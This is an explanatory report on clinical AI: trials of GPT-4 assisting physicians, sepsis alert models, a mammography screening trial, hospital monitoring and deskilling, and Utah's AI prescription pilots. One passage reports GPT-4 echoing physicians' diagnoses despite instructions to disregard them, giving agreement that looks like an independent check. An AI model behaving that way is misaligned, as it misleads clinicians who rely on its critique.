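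In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024; journal version 2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patient cases with no single right answer. One question concerned a 2 cm lump found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans may suit a patient with a short life expectancy.

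Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases with 70 other physicians. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to work as a partner. The physician and the AI each analyzed the case. The AI then described where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and it criticized each diagnosis. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the physician did.

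| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis (means) | 75% | 82% with AI second, 85% with AI first | 87% |

In the first trial, the AI made no clear difference to doctors' scores, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Sánchez points out that this range excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Surprisingly, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than doctors who had access to it. Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors wrote poorer prompts than the researchers, who had refined theirs over several attempts. Doctors may also have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation.

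The scoring may exaggerate the gap. Only 4 of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis and next steps. Most of the rest were for listing possible diagnoses and the evidence about them. A language model can write such a list without fatigue or time pressure, while a busy doctor may reach the right diagnosis without writing down many of her reasons. Goh and colleagues also warn against taking the result as support for using AI without doctors, because people had already interviewed the patients, examined them and chosen which facts to put in the summaries.

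In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, after statistical adjustment, and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. A low percentage could still be a good score, because the graders gave points for any reasonable idea and nobody could have listed them all. The graders took no points away for wrong ideas, so a plan that listed a good treatment and a dangerous one would have earned full credit for the good one. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that doctors with the AI may have scored better partly because their answers were longer.

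*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of studies of doctors using AI, cautions that the scoring, the information in the cases or the way doctors used the software could equally explain why AI seemed to help more with treatment than with diagnosis.

### Did the partnership add anything?

Careful design may explain why Everett and colleagues found a clear benefit this time, with the same six cases and family of model as the first trial, but their doctors were also more used to language models. The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the AI's. That group then rose to 82%, but some of the doctors might have improved simply by looking at the case again. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's 85%, because that comparison is between different doctors.

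The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%, and neither group differed significantly from it. This result could reflect a real partnership or doctors mostly adopting the AI's answers. A team that outperformed the AI would be much better evidence that the doctors had contributed something, but none of the three trials found one.

The averages also hide some decisions that got worse. When the AI gave the second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. One dangerous change could outweigh several small improvements, so a hospital would want to know what happened in that 8%.

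A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, and GPT-4's often wasn't. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether GPT-4's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It did in 3% of cases when GPT-4 answered first and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answer, even though the researchers had told it to disregard that answer. The AI anchored on the doctors, the reverse of what designers usually worry about. A physician who asks for a critique and receives agreement may mistake it for an independent check.

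This weakens a common version of cognitive forcing, in which a doctor commits to a diagnosis and then pastes it into a chatbot. She reaches her diagnosis independently, but the chatbot's answer is then no longer independent of hers. Software can solve this problem by generating the AI's opinion before the doctor enters hers and hiding it until she does.

Doctors did catch some mistakes. In one case, the AI described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever. A participant told it that there was no fever in the case description, and the AI agreed and corrected itself. This is the kind of contribution we would expect from Meehl's exception, because it rests on a specific, easily verified fact that settles the point. Doubt about which of two plausible diagnoses is more likely is a much weaker reason to override a system that scores higher than the doctor.

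### Better than the doctor, or better than both?

Two large reviews seem to reach opposite conclusions about human-AI teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as a clinician does with a predicted risk.

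Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 121 (86%) reported positive results. Reviews differ mostly because they use different comparisons. Strong and colleagues counted a study as positive if clinicians with AI did better than usual practice on the study's own measure, which could be accuracy, speed or how well users liked the software. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people did considerably better with AI than without it. In Goh and colleagues' management trial, doctors using GPT-4 did better than unaided doctors but no better than GPT-4 alone.

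Strong and colleagues stress that the 86% is also not an estimate of how often collaboration works. Many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and only 86 of the 140 compared people with and without AI. Of 67 such comparisons in diagnosis, 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so nearly half could not have shown whether the clinician improved on the AI. Only 4 of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patients' outcomes. Strong and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams seldom did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

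The right comparison depends on the realistic alternative to the team. If a hospital is choosing between doctors with AI and doctors without it, the team only has to do better than doctors alone. If the AI could safely handle the task by itself, which also raises legal questions, patients are worse off with a team that performs worse than the AI. Defenders of human control could still prefer the team for the sake of accountability, but they should say how much accuracy they are willing to give up.

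Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

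A likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. Participants who could identify most of the birds unaided had some basis for rejecting the AI's answers. Those who did barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had very little, so many of their overrides were probably guesses. This suggests that clinicians are less likely to improve decisions on tasks where AI has overtaken them, since their overrides will usually be less reliable. The problem is smaller when the clinician has a separate source of evidence, as when a doctor who reads charts less accurately than an AI can also feel the patient's abdomen.

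### Dividing the cases

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same task at the same time. They propose three ways to separate the roles. In the first, the AI begins, for example by collecting the relevant history from the record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI then drafts the report. In the third, software assigns some cases to the AI, some to radiologists, and the rest to both.

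Dividing cases can beat both the AI and the doctors, even if no one ever corrects anyone else. Suppose a department has 700 routine cases, on which the AI is right 98% of the time and doctors 95%, and 300 unusual ones, on which the AI is right 70% of the time and doctors 85%:

| | Routine cases correct | Unusual cases correct | Total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 686 | 210 | 896 |
| Doctors alone | 665 | 255 | 920 |
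| Routine cases to AI, unusual ones to doctors | 686 | 255 | 941 |

The doctors also read 300 cases instead of 1,000. Nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI on a particular patient, which is the step where doctors went wrong in many of the experiments.

The weak point is the sorting, because an unusual case can look routine and go to the AI. Suppose this happens to 60 unusual cases and the AI gets only half of them right. That is 30 correct decisions where doctors would have made 51, so the total falls by 21 to 920, the same as doctors would have achieved alone. These mistakes are also the least likely to be noticed, because no doctor sees the cases. To find them, a hospital would need to send doctors a random sample of the cases that the AI handles, without telling them the AI's answer.

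Developers can train the model to decide which cases to hand over to clinicians. Everett and colleagues describe earlier research on detecting breast cancer in tissue samples, in which the model learned to do best where pathologists were weakest and to hand over cases when an expert was likely to do better. This works as long as the experts stay the same. If the hospital hires less experienced pathologists, the model will keep sending them cases they can't handle.

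Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that automating the easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones, and that without routine practice they lose the skills those cases require. This is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the loss of skill, but the worry is reasonable, particularly for trainees. Radiologists learn what a tumor looks like partly by seeing thousands of normal scans, so a department that gave all of those scans to an AI would have to find another way to teach its trainees.

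The objection is less convincing as a reason for experienced doctors to keep every routine case. If the AI is more accurate on those cases, patients would be exposed to more errors now so that doctors stay in practice. Doctors could instead practice on fewer cases, including old ones with known outcomes, while the AI decides the rest.

Dividing the work also means that clinicians no longer have a say in each case, but they can help decide which cases the AI may take and when it must hand one over. Shneiderman accepts this kind of advance control for devices that must act quickly. It suits a stream of similar scans better than a ward, where a patient whose case was routine in the morning may be in danger by evening.

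### Sweden's mammography trial

The best test of using AI to divide work is MASAI, a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and the control group kept this arrangement, without AI. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

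Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the mammogram.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
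| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without raising the share of healthy women who had false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new method was not much worse. The margin of error for that difference ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, just inside the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance.

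These results come from real patients in a screening program, which makes them far more persuasive than scores on written cases, but they leave unclear whether finding the extra cancers helped patients. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, in which case finding them exposed women to treatment they didn't need. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how many belong to each group.

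In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and made the decision about it, so the trial supports a more cautious design than Rajpurkar and Topol's third proposal. In effect, the AI replaced the second reader for most women, and the time saved went to those at highest risk. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

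A lone radiologist who sees a low score might search less carefully, as the British readers in the eye-tracking study appeared to do when the AI had missed a cancer. If this happened in Sweden, the cancers the AI helped find more than made up for it. However, the trial used one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists in one country. A program with less experienced readers would have to check that its interval cancers did not increase, since both the AI and the radiologist may have missed these cancers.

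## What keeps clinicians in control once a model is running in a hospital?

In the Swedish trial, researchers counted the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. A hospital that uses a model outside a trial learns about such failures only if someone is assigned to look for them. Its clinicians may have every formal right to question the output and still lose control in practice, because alerts arrive faster than they can check them or because the model becomes less accurate and nobody notices. Sepsis warnings are a well-documented example.

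### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

Epic Systems, whose medical-records software many US hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published the evaluation that gave it an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays but caught only 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases. Clinicians had promptly given antibiotics to 660 of the 843 anyway. That left 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

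Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company had trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognized it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already started treatment. The Michigan team excluded predictions made after clinicians had intervened. An alert triggered by a doctor's own antibiotic order reflects her existing suspicion of sepsis, so it isn't independent evidence that she is right.

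In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites.

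Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected or get far more alerts. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases in time.

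The new version still produces many false alarms, as only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can pass the threshold many times. If every high score triggered an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. At three minutes per alert, that would take 63 to 105 minutes.

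Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those left would still be false. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse or a team meeting could sort true alerts from false ones. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a newer system of this kind in two children's emergency departments, where an alert goes to a nurse and prompts clinicians to call a short meeting about the patient. This spares doctors some interruptions, but whoever sorts the alerts needs time to do it.

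By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health organizations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new alerts saved lives.

### Does confirming an alert save lives?

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) asks clinicians to evaluate each sepsis alert and confirm or dismiss it. Henry and colleagues studied its use at five hospitals in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022). Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

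| | Epic, first version | Epic, second version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | One academic medical center | Four health systems | Five hospitals |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 82% |
| How often alerts were right | 12% of flagged patients had sepsis | 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis | Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated |
| Effect on deaths | Not studied | Not studied | Fewer deaths when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours |

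The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and a clinician's confirmation can be wrong. Still, the high response rate shows that clinicians can engage with frequent alerts, though they often don't. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomized trials, found that when prediction tools had neutral or mixed results, they had often interrupted clinicians and required a response.

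A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

This does not prove that the alerts or the confirmations saved anyone, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect at all. Of 2,000 patients with sepsis, 1,000 have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 1,000 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones:

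| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 800 | 400 | 160 of 1,200 | 13.3% |
| Alert not confirmed | 200 | 600 | 140 of 800 | 17.5% |

The patients with confirmed alerts do better by 4.2 points even though confirmation did nothing. Adams and colleagues could adjust for blood pressure or age, but not for everything that made a case confusing at the bedside or for how busy the ward was. The bias could also make confirmation look less helpful than it was, if doctors confirmed alerts fastest for patients who were visibly dying. And since every patient in the comparison had triggered an alert, it could not show what would have happened without TREWS.

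Other studies have used better comparisons. In a randomized trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) displayed a sepsis warning for some patients and sent it to a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced the COMPOSER system. They compared patients before and after the launch, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall. Warnings can probably speed up treatment when someone is ready to act on them, but the evidence that they save lives is weaker.

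### Clinicians who stop using the tool

TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practice, avoided the problem with the TREWS comparison by randomizing whole practices. The stethoscope records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, then gives a yes-or-no answer for each of three conditions: a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and heart valve disease. Under the trial's protocol, clinicians decided when to use it.

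Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) gave an AI-enabled stethoscope to 96 practices and compared them with 109 that continued as usual (*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). After a year, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, with a margin of error from 14% fewer diagnoses to 2% more. They also did not detect significantly more atrial fibrillation or valve disease, according to Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

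After 12 months, 70% of practices had stopped using the AI stethoscope or were using it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Clinicians used it for 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, and Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that five practices made about a third of the recordings. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the researchers said that the device added extra steps and did not connect well with patients' electronic records.

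Earlier news reports had called the trial a success based on a different analysis, in which patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. The statistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this is no longer a randomized comparison. It also covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the others to their records. Doctors are more likely to use an AI stethoscope when they already suspect heart trouble, so the patients they examined with it would have received more diagnoses anyway. The same kind of selection weakens the TREWS result.

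Clinicians in TRICORDER could choose not to use the device, a form of control that staff on a ward with automatic alerts lack. The reasons they gave for not using it were mostly about convenience, though some may have had good clinical reasons, because two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. Refusing a tool because it is slow is a decision about workload, and is little evidence of whether the doctor could have judged the output well. Patients also lose any benefit the tool would have brought them.

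Connecting the stethoscope to patients' records would probably increase its use. Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, an American trial that put an AI's result inside the reports of routine ECGs, where nearly everyone used it. But a result that appears automatically is harder to refuse, because the doctor can't avoid it by leaving a device in a drawer. She needs a good way to disagree with the result and someone to tell if it is often wrong.

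### Changes that nobody is assigned to find

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and reminds their doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that the algorithm's predictions became seven percentage points worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researcher who led a study of the problem said the algorithm failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. A routine technical check found the decline, which doctors could hardly have noticed themselves because the missed cases produced no reminder.

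Drift is a change in patients, medical practice or data that makes a model less accurate even though nobody has altered it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists new devices and coding systems among the causes. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed even when the AI had become wrong every time, so a hospital can't expect busy staff to notice a gradual decline while caring for patients.

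*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

Yesil's title goes further than this finding, because a project may have had oversight that its publications did not mention. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review, found that researchers report clinicians' involvement inconsistently and often selectively. At St. Michael's, for example, a committee kept reviewing CHARTwatch's alerts. Still, official advice may have contributed to the gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision support, and none suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch.

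### What continuing oversight would contain

Oversight should begin with a silent trial, like the one St. Michael's ran for CHARTwatch. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends using the trial to measure how many alerts the model would generate, how many would be false, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients. The head of health informatics at NYU Langone Health in New York told TechTarget (*6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*) that the health system runs new tools in the background for months, then shows the alerts to a few physicians, who judge whether they are accurate, timely and relevant.

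After launch, the hospital needs a record of overrides and the reasons for them. A count alone is hard to interpret, since a rise from 20% to 35% could mean that the model has deteriorated or that the staff are exhausted. The reasons help to distinguish these explanations:

| Reason for the override | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The team is already treating the problem | Stop the alert once treatment begins |
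| A measurement is wrong or out of date | Repair the data feed |
| The examination does not support the prediction | Check what happened to these patients, and retrain the model or raise the threshold if the clinicians were usually right |
| Nobody had time to assess the patient | Reduce the number of alerts or add staff |

A doctor in a hurry may click the first reason on the menu, so someone should compare a sample of the log entries with the patients' charts. The log also omits patients who never triggered an alert. To find missed cases, the hospital has to review every patient who developed sepsis and check whether the model flagged them in time.

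*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a model can remain accurate on average while failing in one hospital or one group of patients. Checking each group separately is therefore important, but it is difficult when the groups are small. Suppose a model normally catches 60% of sepsis cases, and the hospital checks ten groups with ten cases each per month. By chance alone, the model will catch three or fewer cases in at least one group in about two months out of five. If the committee investigates every dip like this, it will waste much of its time. If it waits six months, a real drop from 60% to 30% will be clear, but by then the model will have missed about 18 extra patients in that group.

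No one has established when monitoring results should prompt a hospital to act. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring AI in use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* says that researchers still have to clarify which measurements should trigger action. Each hospital therefore has to set its own limits, preferably before launch, when nobody yet has a stake in explaining away a bad result.

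Finally, someone must have the authority to switch the model off. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends naming accountable owners and preparing a plan for withdrawing the system. If the plan requires the vendor's agreement or a vote at the next monthly meeting, patients will remain exposed to a faulty model while the hospital waits. A safer rule would let a senior clinician on duty suspend the model at once and have a committee decide later whether to restart it.

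The authority to turn a model off is useful only if the ward can manage without it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently and compare them, but they could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in this position may have no safe way to turn a model off, even if it has the right to.

### Losing the skill to disagree

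Clinicians themselves can also come to depend on AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which this assistance raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. At four Polish centers, they compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

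The study was observational, and the two periods may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI was in use, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that specialists with decades of experience would lose a basic skill within three months.

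Another figure supports the critics. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the earlier period. Since AI usually increases detection, something else probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. But deskilling could also have lowered the doctors' performance with the AI. Sánchez treats the study as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right. Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may only have become used to having the screen direct their attention, and a few weeks without it might have restored their performance.

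The possibility still deserves attention, because lost skill would weaken clinicians' control over interpretation even if the software stayed the same. In the earlier screening example, a doctor's check for a bedside sign moved a flagged patient's chance of disease from 14% to either 45% or 8%. If she were out of practice, she might report the sign in 30% of patients with the disease instead of 50%, and in 20% of those without it instead of 10%. Her examination would then move the chance only to about 20% or 12%, which would rarely change what she does. She would have the same information on the screen, the same time and the same power to override the model, but her examination would give her almost no evidence to weigh against the prediction.

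Deskilling could also make a failing model look better. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors stopped looking for sepsis unless an alert prompted them, many of the cases the model missed would never be recorded as sepsis, and the share of recorded cases that it caught would rise.

Hospitals can guard against this by measuring how well clinicians perform without the AI, as Sánchez recommends. The Polish centers used the date of each examination to decide whether the doctor would have AI. A hospital could keep a similar schedule permanently, with a few days each month without AI, to keep its doctors in practice and reveal any decline. If the AI does improve detection, doctors would miss more adenomas on those days.

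## When may AI act without a clinician's review, and who is responsible?

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a clinician seeing the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Some systems now work without this step, or are on the way to doing so. Health authorities must then decide which tasks software may take over and who is responsible for mistakes that no clinician had a chance to catch.

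### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment often saves a patient's sight, but many people with diabetes skip the regular eye exam that would find the damage. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, the first device to screen for this damage without a specialist reading the images. A clinic worker photographs both eyes. The software then outputs an instruction for the patient's primary care doctor, either to refer her to an eye specialist or to test her again in a year.

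Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, led the trial behind the authorization. The trial enrolled 900 patients in primary care clinics. The software identified 87% of the patients who needed a referral and cleared 91% of those who did not. It missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral, and no specialist would have looked at their photographs.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If all 1,000 get the AI exam during a routine visit, it finds 87 of the 100 and sends about 80 healthy people to a specialist. Now suppose their doctors instead refer all 1,000 to a specialist who catches 95% of cases. If only half of them go, the specialist finds about 48. The AI exam finds more cases, even though it is less accurate, because more people get the exam.

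Low attendance at eye exams is a problem. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people with diabetes either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

Autonomous screening is also becoming an ordinary medical expense. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in July the agency running Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, proposed a new payment category for clinical software. The category would cover retinal AI, among other services, from 2027.

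### Utah's prescription renewals

Retinal software is used to answer one question from a standard set of photographs, and a positive result leads only to another exam. Renewing a prescription, by contrast, gives the patient a drug, and almost anything that has happened to her since her last visit could be a reason to stop it.

Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use the program to renew prescriptions with AI. The system asks a patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the system covered 190 common drugs at launch and cost patients $4 per renewal. It may not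 start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

Doctronic's plan for AI prescription renewals in Utah has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI may send renewals directly, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Although news reports described an AI that prescribes by itself, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in the first phase after seven months. Doctronic was therefore still at A2 on the five-level scale described earlier, where a clinician authorizes each action, though its agreement described a later move to A3.

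Utah has since gone further by letting software start prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health began offering these prescriptions on October 5, 2026, using software that first scores photographs of the patient's face. The pilot covers eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews afterwards, and at least 10% each month after that. The software can advance to the next stage only if its decisions match the reviewers' at least 95% of the time and it misses none of the "hard stops", such as pregnancy, that require a doctor.

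### What the first results show

The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Doctors' response | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
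| Renew | Neither doctor found it appropriate | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

At least one doctor supported 97% of the renewals that the AI recommended. That figure overstates doctors' agreement with the AI, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors approved, and had questioned them at the same 9% rate as the first doctors, another 59 would have been in doubt.

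The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they had no way to notice if the AI had failed to ask about a symptom. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents after about three months. Doctronic itself used a published scale to rate the disagreements between its AI and the doctors, and classed them as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

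A few hundred cases without a serious mistake can't rule out rare harms. Each group of Doctronic's drugs becomes eligible for the second phase after 250 reviewed prescriptions. A system that made a serious mistake once in every 100 renewals would have about an 8% chance of making none in 250. If it made one in every 500, the chance would be 61%, and it would make about 200 serious mistakes over 100,000 renewals. Utah's reviews after the first phase are meant to catch such errors, but reviewers would examine the smallest share of cases in the last phase, when there would be the most patients per reviewer.

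### The case for letting AI act

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, argues that the experiment deserves serious thought. She points out that many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor, and that shortages of rural clinicians and cuts to insurance will make this worse. When patients ask for renewals by email, doctors do the work unpaid. Many prescriptions for chronic conditions barely change from year to year.

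Speed matters too, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills on a Friday may go without them until someone answers her message. An AI is available all weekend and can speak her language. Utah's office has heard users praise the availability and language support, but calls these reports anecdotal.

Requiring a doctor's approval can also make decisions worse. A reviewer improves on a very accurate AI only if she rarely rejects its correct answers, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The Utah figures suggest that reviewers sometimes reject correct answers. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where a first doctor held up a renewal, a second doctor saw no reason to delay it. With only one reviewer, those patients would have waited for their medicine because of which doctor read the request.

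These arguments support letting AI act without a clinician's review. The first phase of Doctronic's pilot can't deliver most of the benefits, because a doctor still reads every case, which saves little time. To learn whether AI frees clinicians for other patients, Utah would have to let it act without that review, so the limits on the later phases matter a great deal.

Legislatures could also make renewals easier by letting pharmacists renew prescriptions, which they generally can't do now. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. A fair trial would compare the AI with a pharmacist as well as with an overworked doctor.

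### The case against

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. Without one, patients could spend months or years on an outdated treatment. The board also complained that it had learned of the program only after the launch.

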